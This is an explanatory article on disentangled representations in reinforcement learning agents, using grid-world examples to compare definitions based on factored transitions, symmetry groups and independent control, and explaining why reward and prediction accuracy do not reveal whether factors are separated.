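# Disentangled representations in reinforcement learning agents

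## What is a disentangled representation in a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulator or a robot's surroundings, and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward. Most current agents are neural networks, which turn an input such as a camera image into an action by computing long lists of numbers whose meaning no programmer chose. These lists are the network's representations of its input. A representation is disentangled when different parts of the list track different properties of the environment. One part might track the agent's position, another the state of a door, and another the colour of the background. Changing only the colour would then leave the position and door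 parts unchanged.

### Where representations sit in an agent

In this field, "state" can mean the world state or the agent's internal state, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives each its own letter. The world state is the full condition of the environment at a given moment. It produces the observation, which is whatever reaches the agent, such as an image. The agent updates its internal state from its previous internal state, its last action and the new observation. The two states coincide only under the simplifying assumption that an observation reveals the whole world state. A policy is the rule that turns the internal state into an action. Disentanglement concerns how the agent's representation relates to properties of the world state, such as position, door and colour.

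*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes the standard arrangement, in which an encoder φ turns the latest observation, or the last few, into a vector z = φ(o), called the representation or code. A policy network ψ then computes the action a = ψ(z). The encoder may need several observations because one can leave out part of the state. For example, a still image does not show how fast a ball is moving. Engineers can train the encoder beforehand or together with the policy. They can also train one network end to end, from pixels to actions, in which case the early layers act as the encoder and there is no marked boundary between encoder and policy.

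Some agents also have a model of the environment, or world model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, lists the elements of a reinforcement learning system as a policy, an environment, a reward signal, a value function (an estimate of the reward still to come from a given state) and, optionally, this model. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the model as predicting the next state and reward from the current state and an action. When the observations are images, the model often predicts a learned code, its latent state, instead of pixels.

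An agent can have a disentangled representation in at least three places: the output of the encoder, the hidden layers of the policy network and the latent state of a world model. In *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied the policy network, using the last layer before the output in plain feed-forward networks and the recurrent state in most of the networks with memory. A result for one place does not carry over to another. For example, the first layer of a policy network typically takes weighted sums of all the encoder's outputs, so it can mix again what the encoder had separated.

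### Two codes for one grid

A factor of variation is a property of the environment that can change while the others stay fixed. The image collection 3D Shapes, a common test bed, has six: floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation. *DARLA* (2017), an early attempt to bring disentanglement into reinforcement learning, took its definition from work on images. Under this definition, a representation is disentangled if a single unit, or a group of units, is sensitive to changes in one factor and invariant to changes in the others.

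For example, suppose an agent stands on a grid at position (x, y). The action "right" adds 1 to x, and the action "up" adds 1 to y. The factors are x and y, since each can change while the other stays fixed. One encoder stores the pair (x, y), and another stores u = x + y and v = x − y. When the agent moves from (3, 1), a square away from the edges, the codes change as follows.

| | x | y | u = x + y | v = x − y |
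|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| After "right" from the start | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| After "up" from the start | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Both codes hold the same information, since we can recover x and y from u and v as x = (u + v)/2 and y = (u − v)/2. The (x, y) code is disentangled because a step right or up changes only one of its numbers. The (u, v) code is entangled because u and v each depend on both x and y, so either step changes both numbers.

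That verdict depends on taking a "part" of a code to be one of its numbers, or a fixed set of them. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) use a broader definition in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*. Their example is a similar grid, with an object that moves in four directions, changes colour and reappears on the opposite side when it steps over the edge. Their definition requires the space of codes to split into independent subspaces, each affected by only one kind of change. The subspaces need not line up with the individual numbers, and they explicitly accept any rotation of the position axes. Apart from a flip and a stretch, (u, v) is (x, y) turned by 45 degrees. Steps to the right move the code along one diagonal of the (u, v) plane and steps up move it along the other, so the code meets their definition for horizontal and vertical movement.

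This difference is real, and neither side is mistaken. A linear layer can easily undo a rotation, so a rotated code is as good as an unrotated one for many purposes. It is less useful to a person who inspects a network neuron by neuron, and Wang and colleagues also compute their scores neuron by neuron. "Disentangled" on its own usually has this stricter meaning, and (u, v) does not meet it.

### Where the idea came from

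The idea of a disentangled representation is older than the term, and one early version already involved reward. *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* (Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison, 1989) starts from an animal's need to work out whether a sensory event reliably predicts reward or punishment. To do this, the animal has to know how often the event occurs anyway. If the variables of a sensory code are independent, the frequency of any combination can be calculated from the frequencies of the single variables. For example, if a light is on a tenth of the time and a tone sounds a fifth of the time, they will coincide a fiftieth of the time. The animal can then judge a coincidence that goes with food against that baseline, without keeping a separate count for every possible pair.

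Schmidhuber (1992), in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, proposed a way to train networks towards factorial codes, in which the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols. Each unit has a predictor trained to guess its value from all the other units, while the unit is trained to take values that its predictor cannot guess. In his example, which is similar to the grid, if several objects move independently, different code symbols should represent their positions.

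Schmidhuber also distinguished invertibility, which means that the input can be reconstructed from the code, from independence, which concerns how the code divides up the information. He noted that a single real-valued unit can in theory satisfy invertibility. For example, on a ten-by-ten grid with coordinates from 0 to 9, the number 10x + y encodes both coordinates, so 31 means x = 3 and y = 1. This code keeps all the information but does not represent x and y in separate units.

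Independence and disentanglement can differ, though. They agree if the agent is equally likely to be on any square of the grid, since x and y are then independent, while u and v are not, because they are always both even or both odd. But if the agent keeps walking along the diagonal, x and y rise and fall together. Requiring independent code symbols would then count against the (x, y) code, even though x and y can still change separately. Such correlations are normal in reinforcement learning because the data come from the agent's own behaviour. As the blog post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* points out, the factors also change over time as the agent learns and acts, and objects can affect one another by colliding.

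Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) described disentangling in the terms now used in *Representation Learning*. They suggested that a learning algorithm's success depends largely on how much its representation will "entangle and hide" the factors behind the data. They expected these factors to change more or less independently, with only a few changing from one moment to the next. They also distinguished disentangling from invariance. An invariant feature discards information by ignoring some kind of change, whereas disentangling keeps that information and represents it separately. Because one rarely knows in advance which factors a later task will need, they thought it safest to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as is practical.

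This advice doesn't quite fit reinforcement learning, where the agent usually already has a task with a reward. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, which needs to know the positions and speeds of other vehicles but not the colour of the buildings. They argue that a representation with too much information can slow learning down, and one with too little rules out the best policy. An encoder used only for driving can therefore discard the buildings' colour. If the same encoder must later serve a different task, Bengio and colleagues' argument applies again.

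Another option is to keep irrelevant information in a separate part of the representation. *CausalDreamer* (2026) does this in a world model. It starts from a frozen tokenizer, a network that turns each video frame into an array of numbers, and learns from that array a code divided into four equal groups. There is one group for each combination of whether the agent can control something and whether it matters for reward. The four groups together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the tokenizer's array. This division is coarser than one part per factor, since an agent's x and y coordinates could both fall in the same group, whether or not they are mixed together there. The group labels also describe only what each group is designed to capture, which may differ from what it contains after training.

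### Present, arranged by factor, used

Suppose the agent on the grid earns its reward by reaching the column x = 5 from the left. With the (x, y) code, a good policy is "go right while x is less than 5". With the (u, v) code, the same policy is "go right while u + v is less than 10". The two agents take the same action on every square and collect the same reward, so their only differences are internal.

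This lets us distinguish three claims that are often grouped together. The weakest is that the information is present. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a factor from the activations. Even a very simple probe can recover x perfectly from the (u, v) code, because x is half of u plus half of v. A probe's success on the whole code therefore shows that the code contains x, but not whether any single number in it follows x alone.

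The claim that the code is arranged by factor is stronger in one respect, and it holds for (x, y) but not for (u, v). But a code arranged by factor can still be incomplete. An agent trained only to reach column 5 could have an encoder that stores x and drops y. Its one number responds only to x, but the code is useless for any task that involves y. People who measure disentanglement therefore generally also consider informativeness, which is how well the factors can be predicted from the whole representation.

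Whether a factor influences an agent's behaviour is a separate question from whether the agent's representation contains that factor or separates it from others. In the column task, the agent with the (x, y) code stores y separately, but its policy gives y no weight, so overwriting the stored y with any value would not change the action. The agent with the (u, v) code makes full use of x, even though no single number in its code stands for x. Evidence that a factor is present, separated or used is therefore not automatically evidence for the other two, and treating it as if it were causes a fair amount of confusion.

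### What the property would be good for

One reason to want a disentangled representation is that people can inspect it more easily. Wang and colleagues point out that robots are often safety-critical, and that a policy is hard to understand when several neurons jointly produce one behaviour, even in a small network. In a walking robot, they would like to find one neuron whose value follows the phase of the gait and another that accounts for recovery from a slip. Someone watching those two neurons could then tell what the robot was doing, and perhaps notice when its behaviour was about to change.

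Disentangled representations are also easier to reuse when the environment changes. In *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023) explain that when an agent learns from images, a new background colour alters many pixels and can shift its whole representation, so the policy fails although the task hasn't changed. If colour had its own part of the representation, the other parts would keep values familiar from training. World models could benefit similarly. In *Deep Learning of Representations*, Bengio (2013) makes the general point that a learner with separated factors could adapt to new observations by changing only the parts of its model that concern the relevant factors. If the grid's floor turns slippery and "right" now moves the agent two squares, a model built on (x, y) has to correct only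 its prediction for x, while one built on (u, v) has to correct both of its predictions.

Even if a disentangled code confines the change to one part, an unfamiliar value there can still disrupt a policy that depends on that part. Experiments are needed to determine whether agents with more disentangled codes handle new conditions better.

A disentangled representation can also make it easier to check which cue a policy follows. The blog post on disentanglement in reinforcement learning gives the example of a driving agent trained where aggressive drivers often have green cars. The agent may learn to store colour and aggression together, and then make mistakes in a city where the two are unrelated. If it stored colour and driving style separately, an engineer could change the stored colour alone and see whether the car brakes, which is impossible when a single number encodes both. The policy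 could still rely on colour, but this would be easier to detect. However, the correlation that makes this check useful also makes the separation hard to learn, because methods that push features towards independence cannot easily give two correlated factors separate features.

In the grid example, it is easy to tell whether a representation is disentangled because the codes are written down. For a trained agent, we have a few hundred or a few thousand activations, a record of what it did and, if it runs in a simulator, perhaps a list of the true factors to compare with. For a real robot, we may not have even that list. Wang and colleagues stress that robot learning has no equivalent of the six known factors of 3D Shapes, because the behaviours emerge in training and nobody knows beforehand what they will be. We can't infer disentanglement from high reward, as the two agents in the column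 task show, or from a successful probe. A more basic difficulty is that disentanglement is, as Raman, Sharma and colleagues at Brown University write, "poorly defined for sequential data". The definition in *DARLA* came from work on still images, but an agent's world changes over time.

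## What counts as a separate factor when the environment changes over time?

A definition of a separate factor made for still images can only use the properties that differ from one picture to the next. An environment also has rules for how it changes from one step to the next, and researchers have used these rules to define a separate factor in several ways. One definition is based on which variables each variable depends on from one step to the next. Another is based on kinds of change that leave everything else the same, and a third on what the agent can change separately. In an empty grid that wraps around at its edges, the agent's column and row are factors under all of these definitions, but the definitions give different results for backgrounds, walls and locked doors.

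### Variables with their own transition rules

A Markov decision process, the standard model of a reinforcement learning task, includes a transition probability P(s′ | s, a), which is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. In a factored Markov decision process, the state is a list of variables s₁, …, sₙ, and the transition probability is a product with one term per variable:

P(s′ | s, a) = P(s₁′ | parents of s₁, a) × … × P(sₙ′ | parents of sₙ, a)

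This form is useful when each variable has only a few parents, which are the current variables that its next value depends on. In the grid with ten columns, ten rows and a background that drifts between five colours by itself, the next column depends on the current column and the action, the next row on the current row and the action, and the next colour only on the current colour. For one action, a full transition table has 500 × 500 = 250,000 entries, while the three separate tables have 100 + 100 + 25 = 225.

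In the open part of the grid, the entangled code from the previous section, with u = x + y and v = x − y, also satisfies this definition. Each action changes u and v by fixed amounts, so each number's next value depends only on its current value and the action. The entangled code stops satisfying the definition at the edge. If "right" leaves the agent where it is in the last column, the next x still depends only on the current x. But predicting whether u will increase requires knowing whether the agent is in the last column, which depends on both u and v.

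Random transitions also distinguish the pair x and y from the pair u and v. Suppose the action "right" works nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves the agent in place. Then x may change while y stays the same, and the transition probability is still a product of one term for x and one for y. But u and v either both increase or both stay the same. If they had separate terms, each with a 90% chance of an increase, there would be an 18% chance that only one of them changes, which never happens.

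Factors in this sense can influence one another, though each variable still has its own term. If a wall blocks part of one row, the next value of x also depends on y, so y becomes a parent of x.

### Changes that leave everything else alone

Higgins and colleagues start from transformations of the world rather than from variables. They require these transformations to form a group, which means that chaining any two gives another in the group, one leaves everything unchanged, and each has an inverse that cancels it. Because their grid wraps around, "left" always cancels "right". Horizontal moves form one group, vertical moves another, and steps around a colour wheel a third. The full group is their product, G = Gₓ × Gᵧ × G_c.

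Let f be the map from world states to codes. The definition first requires that

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

for every transformation g and world state w. In words, changing the world and then encoding it must give the same result as encoding it first and then applying a matching change to the code. A map with this property is called equivariant. The independent subspaces described earlier then get a formula, with one part of the code per group:

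(gₓ, gᵧ, g_c) · (zₓ, zᵧ, z_c) = (gₓ · zₓ, gᵧ · zᵧ, g_c · z_c)

A part may contain several numbers, and sometimes it has to. Higgins and colleagues also define a stronger, linear version, in which each transformation acts on the code as a matrix. For the wrapping grid, this works if the code stores the column x as a point on a circle, using the two numbers cos(2πx/N) and sin(2πx/N), where N is the number of columns. "Right" then rotates the point by one Nth of a circle. Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, argue that one number per coordinate is too few. With one number, each move right would multiply it by the same constant. Since N moves right return the agent to its starting column, the constant must be 1 or −1, and the number can distinguish at most two columns. A linear code for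 the agent's position therefore needs four numbers, although the position has only two coordinates.

Under the definition, an object's orientation counts as one factor, even though it may seem natural to use three, one for rotation about each axis. Turning an object by 90 degrees about one axis and then about another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order, so the group of rotations doesn't split into a product of three groups, one per axis.

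### Things the agent can change separately

Thomas, Beaudoin and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling the independently controllable factors of variation by interacting with the world*, tie factors to what an agent can do. Their hypothesis is that some aspects of an environment each have a policy that changes them while changing little else. Let h be the code before the agent follows such a policy and h′ the code afterwards. Each candidate factor is a vector φ that stands for an intended change in the code, and it has its own policy. Training rewards that policy for "selectivity":

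S(h, φ) = E[ log ( A(h′, h, φ) / average of A(h′, h, φ̃) over candidate factors φ̃ ) ]

Here A measures how well the actual change h′ − h matches φ, and E averages over what happens when the agent follows the policy for φ. In one version, A is the dot product of h′ − h and φ, or zero if the dot product is negative. The environment supplies no reward. A policy scores well when the change it causes matches its own factor much better than it matches the other candidates.

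We can compute selectivity for the grid with four equally likely candidate factors, one per direction, each equal to the change that its action makes. In the (x, y) code, "right" changes the code by (1, 0). This change scores 1 against its own factor and 0 against the other three, so the average score is 1/4 and the selectivity is log 4, or about 1.39. In a code that stores x and x + y, "right" changes the code by (1, 1) and "up" changes it by (0, 1). These effects overlap, so selectivity drops to about 0.98 for "right" and 0.69 for "up".

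The (u, v) code also scores log 4, because its changes for "right" and "up" are still at right angles. This version of the objective therefore gives the same score whether or not each factor lines up with a single number. Thomas and colleagues also tried a version that assigns each factor to one number. With one-step policies, that version favours (x, y). But "right" followed by "up" adds 2 to u and leaves v unchanged, so an agent with two-step policies can also control u separately. Whether a factor is independently controllable therefore depends on how long a policy may run.

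In the experiments, an agent moved around a small maze that it saw as a 64 × 64 pixel image, and an encoder compressed each image into two numbers. The encoder was trained for both selectivity and image reconstruction. To make the task harder, the agent was also given a duplicate "up" action and a diagonal action. The changes in the two numbers fell into four clusters, one for each direction along x and y. The duplicate action joined the existing "up" cluster, and the diagonal action had no significant cluster of its own.

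In another grid, eight actions moved two handwritten digits. Training on selectivity alone, without reconstruction, produced, for each of the digits' four coordinates, at least one feature that varied almost linearly with it. These demonstrations used very small environments, and Thomas and colleagues also report that training was unstable and that the model often found only some of the possible changes.

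### What acting adds to watching

Suppose an object can be red, green or blue, and one action changes its colour. In one world the order is red, green, blue, and in another it is red, blue, green. The two worlds produce the same still images, so no method that uses only still images can learn what the action does. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues turn this example into a theorem that a learner needs transitions to satisfy the symmetry definition. A transition consists of an observation, the action taken and the observation that followed.

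The theorem concerns how the code should change, not whether it can separate the factors. Using only still images from their wrapping grid, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a short code and reconstructs them. The code's two numbers matched x and y up to scale. They needed transitions to train a second network to predict how each action changes the code, including the jump from one edge to the other.

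They also trained a model called Forward-VAE, which learns the code together with one matrix per action. They built the separation in by letting each matrix change only two of the code's four numbers. The learned matrices were very close to the ideal ones, with a mean squared difference of around 10⁻⁴. When they removed this restriction, the matrices still described the effects of the actions, but the code mixed x and y, so labelled actions weren't enough to separate the two without the restriction.

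Quessard, Barrett and Clements (2020), in *Learning Disentangled Representations and Group Structure of Dynamical Environments*, replaced that restriction with a penalty. Their model represents each action as a combination of rotations of the code, each in a single plane and with its own learned angle. The model encodes an image, applies the rotations for the next few actions, and decodes the results, which it is trained to match to the real images. The penalty is the sum of the squares of all an action's angles except the largest. It encourages each action to rotate the code in only one plane, without anyone specifying which.

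On a 10 × 10 wrapping grid, the model represented each state with four numbers and each action with six rotation angles. When trained with the penalty, it learned to rotate one pair of numbers by a tenth of a circle for "up" and "down", and the other pair by the same amount for "left" and "right". The penalty term ended at 0.00012, compared with 0.32 for a model trained without it. Both models learned the grid's wrapping structure, but in the unpenalized model each action affected more of the four numbers.

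Quessard and colleagues then removed all visual clues by giving every square its own arbitrary label instead of an image. Their method still recovered the grid's structure, while two autoencoders trained on single observations recovered none of it. Of the results discussed here, this is the clearest evidence that actions provide information that can't be found in appearances.

They also trained the model on a teapot with six rotation actions and two actions that cycled through five background colours. From one run of 1,000 random actions, it learned a five-number code in which the rotations changed three numbers and the colour actions changed the other two. The three rotation axes stayed together in one part of the code, as the symmetry definition requires. In a third environment, a ball moved over a sphere by continuous rotations, and the model learned a three-number code in which rotation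 about each axis used a single angle. All these environments were explicitly symmetric, and the model was always given the agent's action.

Painter, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2020), in *Linear Disentangled Representations and Unsupervised Action Estimation*, tested whether standard autoencoders learn linear disentangled representations without being trained to. They trained six kinds on a grid whose edges wrap around, then searched each model's code for rotations that matched the actions. Using these rotations to predict the image after an action gave average errors between 0.045 and 0.108, compared with 0.011 for Forward-VAE. Forward-VAE has an advantage in this test because it is trained to have this property. They also propose a model that needs no action labels because it infers each action from the observations before and after it.

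### Backgrounds, walls and locks

The grids in these experiments are unusually tidy. With a few ordinary features added, the definitions give different answers.

| Feature | Factored process | Symmetry groups | Independent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background that cycles through colours by itself | A factor with its own term | A factor, since its changes form a group | Not a factor, since no policy changes it |
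| Edge that stops the agent | x and y keep separate terms | No group, since "right" has no single inverse | x and y remain separately controllable |
| Wall inside the grid | y becomes a parent of x | The symmetry fails near the wall | The agent may need a detour to change x alone |
| Lock that opens once and stays open | A factor, with position among its parents | Outside any group, since nothing undoes it | A factor, if the agent can open it and return to its place |

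The background is often what engineers most want to separate from the rest, but an agent that represents only what it can control has no part for it. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features* (Kooi, Hoogendoorn and Francois-Lavet, 2022) keeps both kinds of information by dividing the code into a controllable part and an uncontrollable part. The uncontrollable part is trained to predict its own next value without using the action. The prediction for the controllable part uses the action and the whole code, because a maze's walls never respond to the agent but determine whether its next move succeeds. This is a factored process with two blocks, in which the uncontrollable block is a parent of the controllable one but not the reverse.

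In tests with four mazes, the controllable part of the representation tracked the agent's position and the uncontrollable part identified the maze. In a game where a paddle catches a falling ball, the controllable part represented the paddle and the uncontrollable part represented the ball. The method also separated the agent from the walls in randomly generated mazes with over 25 million possible layouts.

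A common alternative is to train the controllable part by guessing which action the agent took, from the codes before and after it. This worked less well in the random mazes. If walls block three directions, three different actions leave the agent in the same place, so it is impossible to tell from the codes which of the three it took.

Kooi and colleagues caution that in complex environments an agent may only partly control some features. For example, a crowd that moves out of a robot's way responds to the robot but also moves by itself. Like the four groups in *CausalDreamer*, each part of their split can contain several factors.

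Walls and locks are a problem for the symmetry definition because every member of a group must have an inverse. "Left" undoes "right" from the second-last column of a grid, but not from the last column, where "right" does nothing and "left" then moves the agent away from where it started. A lock that never closes again is a bigger problem because no action undoes opening it. Higgins and colleagues' definition doesn't cover such events, and Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that an action like eating an item may be irreversible and so fall outside any group of symmetries.

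In *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world*, Dean, Alonso and Mondragón (2023) drop the requirement that an agent's actions form a group. They treat two action sequences as the same if both lead to the same result from every state, then study how the distinct sequences combine. In a 2 × 2 wrapping grid, where "left" and "right" have the same effect, all possible sequences reduce to four: stay, move sideways, move vertically, or do both. These four form a group, but Dean and colleagues also extend equivariance and disentanglement to worlds where the distinct sequences don't form one.

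Dropping the requirement that moves have inverses solves the problem at the edge of the grid. Horizontal and vertical moves in a walled-in grid don't interfere with each other, so they still split into two sets. But this doesn't solve the problem of a wall inside the grid. Suppose the agent is at (4, 4) and a wall fills the square (5, 4). "Right" then "up" leads to (4, 5), because the wall blocks the first move, while "up" then "right" leads to (5, 5). Horizontal and vertical moves now interfere with each other, so they no longer split into two sets.

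### Symmetries that hold only in places

Caselles-Dupré and colleagues had already noted that an obstacle breaks the grid's symmetry only nearby. Opperman, Alonso and Mondragón (2026), in *Groupoid-Based Internal State Representations for Reinforcement Learning with Local Symmetries*, build on this idea with a groupoid, a structure in which every transformation still has an inverse but leads only from one particular state to another. We can chain two transformations only if the second starts where the first ends. Two states are locally alike if a transformation between them matches up their actions so that transitions and rewards agree, even if no symmetry holds across the whole environment.

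Opperman and colleagues tested this on wrapping grids with randomly placed obstacles. The agent sees only the 3 × 3 window around it. If one window is a rotation or reflection of another, the agent treats the two places as the same type and shares what it has learned between them. In one dense 200 × 200 grid, this reduced 40,000 squares to about 1,350 types. They report that the agent started more slowly than standard Q-learning, which learns a separate value for every state and action, but then overtook it in large and dense grids. In sparse grids it overgeneralized because most windows were empty. An empty window to the left of the goal looks the same as one to the right, but the agent should move in opposite directions in the two places.

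The proposal does not fully explain what counts as a factor. It identifies which places are alike, but disentanglement requires identifying which things vary separately. An agent could share everything it learns between matching windows and still not represent x and y separately. The framework also still doesn't cover locks, because every transformation in a groupoid must have an inverse.

### More than one correct list

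Even without obstacles, a definition can allow several lists of factors. Higgins and colleagues point out that we can split their grid's group into horizontal position, vertical position and colour, or just into position and colour. A code that mixes horizontal and vertical position in one part is disentangled only under the second split.

There are also stranger ways to split an environment into factors. In a wrapping grid with ten columns, we can describe the column by whether it is odd or even and by its remainder after division by 5. Moving five steps right changes only whether the column is odd or even, and moving six steps right changes only the remainder. Higgins and colleagues give a similar example with four columns, but a cycle of four doesn't split this way. They assume that the world has a "natural" decomposition, which an agent might discover by acting, and leave finding it to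 future work.

We can describe a robot's position on an open plane by Cartesian coordinates x and y, or by polar coordinates, the distance r from a post at the origin and the angle θ around it. Both give the same information, except that the angle is undefined at the post. A robot at (3, 4) is 5 metres from the post at an angle of about 53 degrees.

| Action | x | y | r | θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
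| None | 3 | 4 | 5 | 53° |
| Step 1 metre right | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 45° |
| Move 1 metre away from the post | 3.6 | 4.8 | 6 | 53° |
| Circle the post by 90° | −4 | 3 | 5 | 143° |

For a robot that steps right and up, x and y are the separately controllable factors, and each has fewer parents than r or θ would. The reverse is true for a robot that circles the post and moves towards or away from it. Under the symmetry definition, the factors also depend on which transformations are chosen. If a robot can both step sideways and circle the post, the order of its moves matters, so by that definition its position is a single factor.

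The task can favour yet another choice of factors. Suppose the robot steps right and up but earns its reward for staying within 10 metres of the post. The transitions are simplest in x and y, while the reward depends only on the distance r. Any claim that an agent has learned "the true factors" therefore needs a criterion, such as the fewest parents, separate control by the available actions or relevance to the reward. Proofs that a learner can recover the factors include such a criterion in their assumptions. When researchers instead compare a code with a simulator's ground-truth factors, those factors may just be the variables the programmer chose to store.

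## Why do accurate prediction and high reward not show that factors are separated?

Even if everyone agrees that the factors of the grid are x and y, an agent's accuracy and reward don't show whether its code represents them separately. For any code, many others hold the same information in a different arrangement, and each supports exactly the same predictions and actions.

### Re-encoding an agent without changing what it does

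Let s be the state as one code describes it, and let g be an invertible function, which means that we can turn z = g(s) back into s = g⁻¹(z). Suppose an agent with the code s has a transition model P(s′ | s, a), a reward model R(s, a) and a policy π(a | s). We can build a twin that stores z instead, by undoing g before applying each function:

P̃(z′ | z, a) = P(g⁻¹(z′) | g⁻¹(z), a)

R̃(z, a) = R(g⁻¹(z), a)

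π̃(a | z) = π(a | g⁻¹(z))

The twin's encoder is the original encoder followed by g. (If the code is continuous, the transition density also needs a factor for how much g stretches or squeezes the space, but the probability of any event stays the same.)

When both agents receive the same observation, the original stores s and the twin stores z = g(s). Since π̃(a | z) = π(a | s), they choose each action with the same probability. They also predict the same reward, and the twin gives g(s′) the same probability that the original gives the next state s′. The same is true at every later step, so we can't tell the agents apart by their predictions, actions or rewards, however long we run them.

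The grid's two codes are related in this way, with s = (x, y) and g(s) = (u, v). We have already seen the column-task policy in both codes. Away from the edges, the transition and reward rules correspond as follows.

| | Code (x, y) | Code (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of "right" | x rises by 1 | u rises by 1 and v rises by 1 |
| Effect of "up" | y rises by 1 | u rises by 1 and v falls by 1 |
| Reward for reaching column 5 | when x = 5 | when u + v = 10 |

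Both sets of rules predict every move without error, even though "right" changes one number in the (x, y) code and two in the (u, v) code.

Some codes are far stranger than (u, v). On a ten-by-ten grid, a two-digit code can assign the 100 squares to the 100 digit pairs in 100! ways, or about 10¹⁵⁸. Only 2 × 10! × 10! of these, about 26 trillion, use one digit for x and the other for y. All 100! codes support perfect prediction and an optimal policy, so accuracy and reward alone don't show that a code separates x and y. Training doesn't pick a code at random, so these counts aren't probabilities. The same freedom to choose among codes underlies a theorem, discussed in the next section, that unsupervised learning can't recover the factors without further assumptions.

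*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) describes this freedom as a gauge symmetry, a term from physics for a change of description that leaves every measured quantity the same. Many codes are indistinguishable if we record only a model's ordinary outputs, but fewer are if we also record what happens after interventions on the model's mechanisms. The framework is purely theoretical and concerns encoders paired with an energy function, which scores possible values of the code, rather than agents with policies.

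### What a change in the environment can reveal

If the action "right" is changed to move the agent half as far, the (x, y) agent has to relearn one rule and the (u, v) agent two, as with the slippery floor described earlier.

Both agents can reach perfect performance again, because the re-encoding argument also applies to the changed grid. They differ in how much they must relearn, so we have to measure how fast they adapt as well as how well they perform in the end.

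The result of this test depends on which change we make. If a steady wind pushes the agent one square right and one square up at every step, both the x rule and the y rule are wrong. In the (u, v) code, u rises by an extra 2 at every step but the rule for v still holds, so the (u, v) agent has less to relearn. Fast adaptation to one kind of change is therefore evidence only about factors that match that change.

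The count of rules also assumes that the model predicts each number separately. A model could instead store u and v, compute x from them, move x, and convert the result back to u and v. It would need only one correction, even though its stored code is entangled.

If an agent with separated factors and one with entangled factors choose the same action for every observation, and neither is still learning, changing the environment will not distinguish them. Real networks usually agree only on observations like those in their training data, so an unfamiliar background can make them behave differently. But one of them may fail there for reasons unrelated to entanglement.

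### What can favour one code over another

The re-encoding argument shows which codes are possible, but it doesn't show which ones training produces. A real network has to compute with its code using limited capacity. If a code assigns digit pairs to squares arbitrarily, the model needs a separate table entry for each square and action, and that table may not fit in a small network. A model that uses (x, y) only has to add 1. But limited capacity does little to rule out (u, v), because a network can recover (x, y) from it with two weighted sums.

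A sparsity penalty, which discourages changing many numbers at once, can distinguish these two codes. Dividing u and v by √2 makes distances the same in both codes, which allows a fair comparison. "Right" then changes (x, y) by (1, 0) and the scaled (u, v) by about (0.71, 0.71). The squares of the changes add up to 1 in both cases, so a penalty on squares is the same for both codes. The absolute changes add up to 1 for (x, y) and about 1.41 for the scaled (u, v), so a penalty on absolute changes is lower for (x, y). Quessard and colleagues penalised extra rotation angles for a similar purpose.

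Architecture can also encourage disentanglement, for instance if each part of a model receives only some of the code's numbers. Any of these pressures can make a disentangled code more likely, but someone still has to inspect the trained agent to find out whether they worked.

### A missing factor is not an entangled one

An entangled code still contains every factor, so an agent can use it to predict accurately and earn high reward. The column-task agent that stores only x can also earn the highest possible reward, even though it has lost y.

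Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a world model can leave something out without affecting planning. Many planning methods estimate the value of a state by looking one step ahead. Given a policy π and a function v that assigns each state a provisional value, the new estimate for state s is

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

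Here the policy supplies the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, and the discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same estimate in every state for every policy and function in those sets, no matter how else the models differ.

For example, a faulty model of the grid might predict x correctly but always put the agent in row 0. Let γ be 0.9, and let v be 1 for every square in column 4. From (3, 1), "right" leads to (4, 1) in the true model and to (4, 0) in the faulty one. Neither move earns a reward, so both models give an estimate of 0.9. They also agree for every other v that depends only on x. But if v is the row number y, the true model gives 0.9 and the faulty one gives 0.

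With 100 squares and four actions, a model consists of 400 probability distributions over the next square, each with 99 free numbers, or 39,600 in total. If moves never fail, equivalence for all policies and all functions of x requires each distribution to put all its probability in the correct column, but allows any division of that probability among the ten rows. This leaves nine free numbers per distribution, or 3,600 in total, all concerning y. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, until at most the true model remains.

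A model that leaves out details of the environment can even lead to better policies. Grimm and colleagues collected transitions from random actions in a four-room maze, a game of catching a falling ball and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. They trained models of limited capacity on these transitions, either for value equivalence or, as is usual, to give the observed transitions high probability. The value-equivalent models generally led to better policies, especially when capacity was most limited. As *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) points out, conventional training does not account for how an agent will use its model and may fit irrelevant aspects of the environment. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a world model need only capture what its purpose requires.

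These results concern models, and Grimm and colleagues leave open whether value equivalence also determines a suitable code. But the difference between mixing and dropping a factor matters when the task changes. If the goal moves to row 7, the agent with the (u, v) code can still compute y and needs only a new policy, while an agent that dropped y has to retrain its encoder. A probe for y would reveal this difference before the change, even though the agents' reward in the column task would not. Comparisons of entangled and disentangled agents therefore need to control for informativeness, as a robot study discussed later does.

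### The same picture from two different networks

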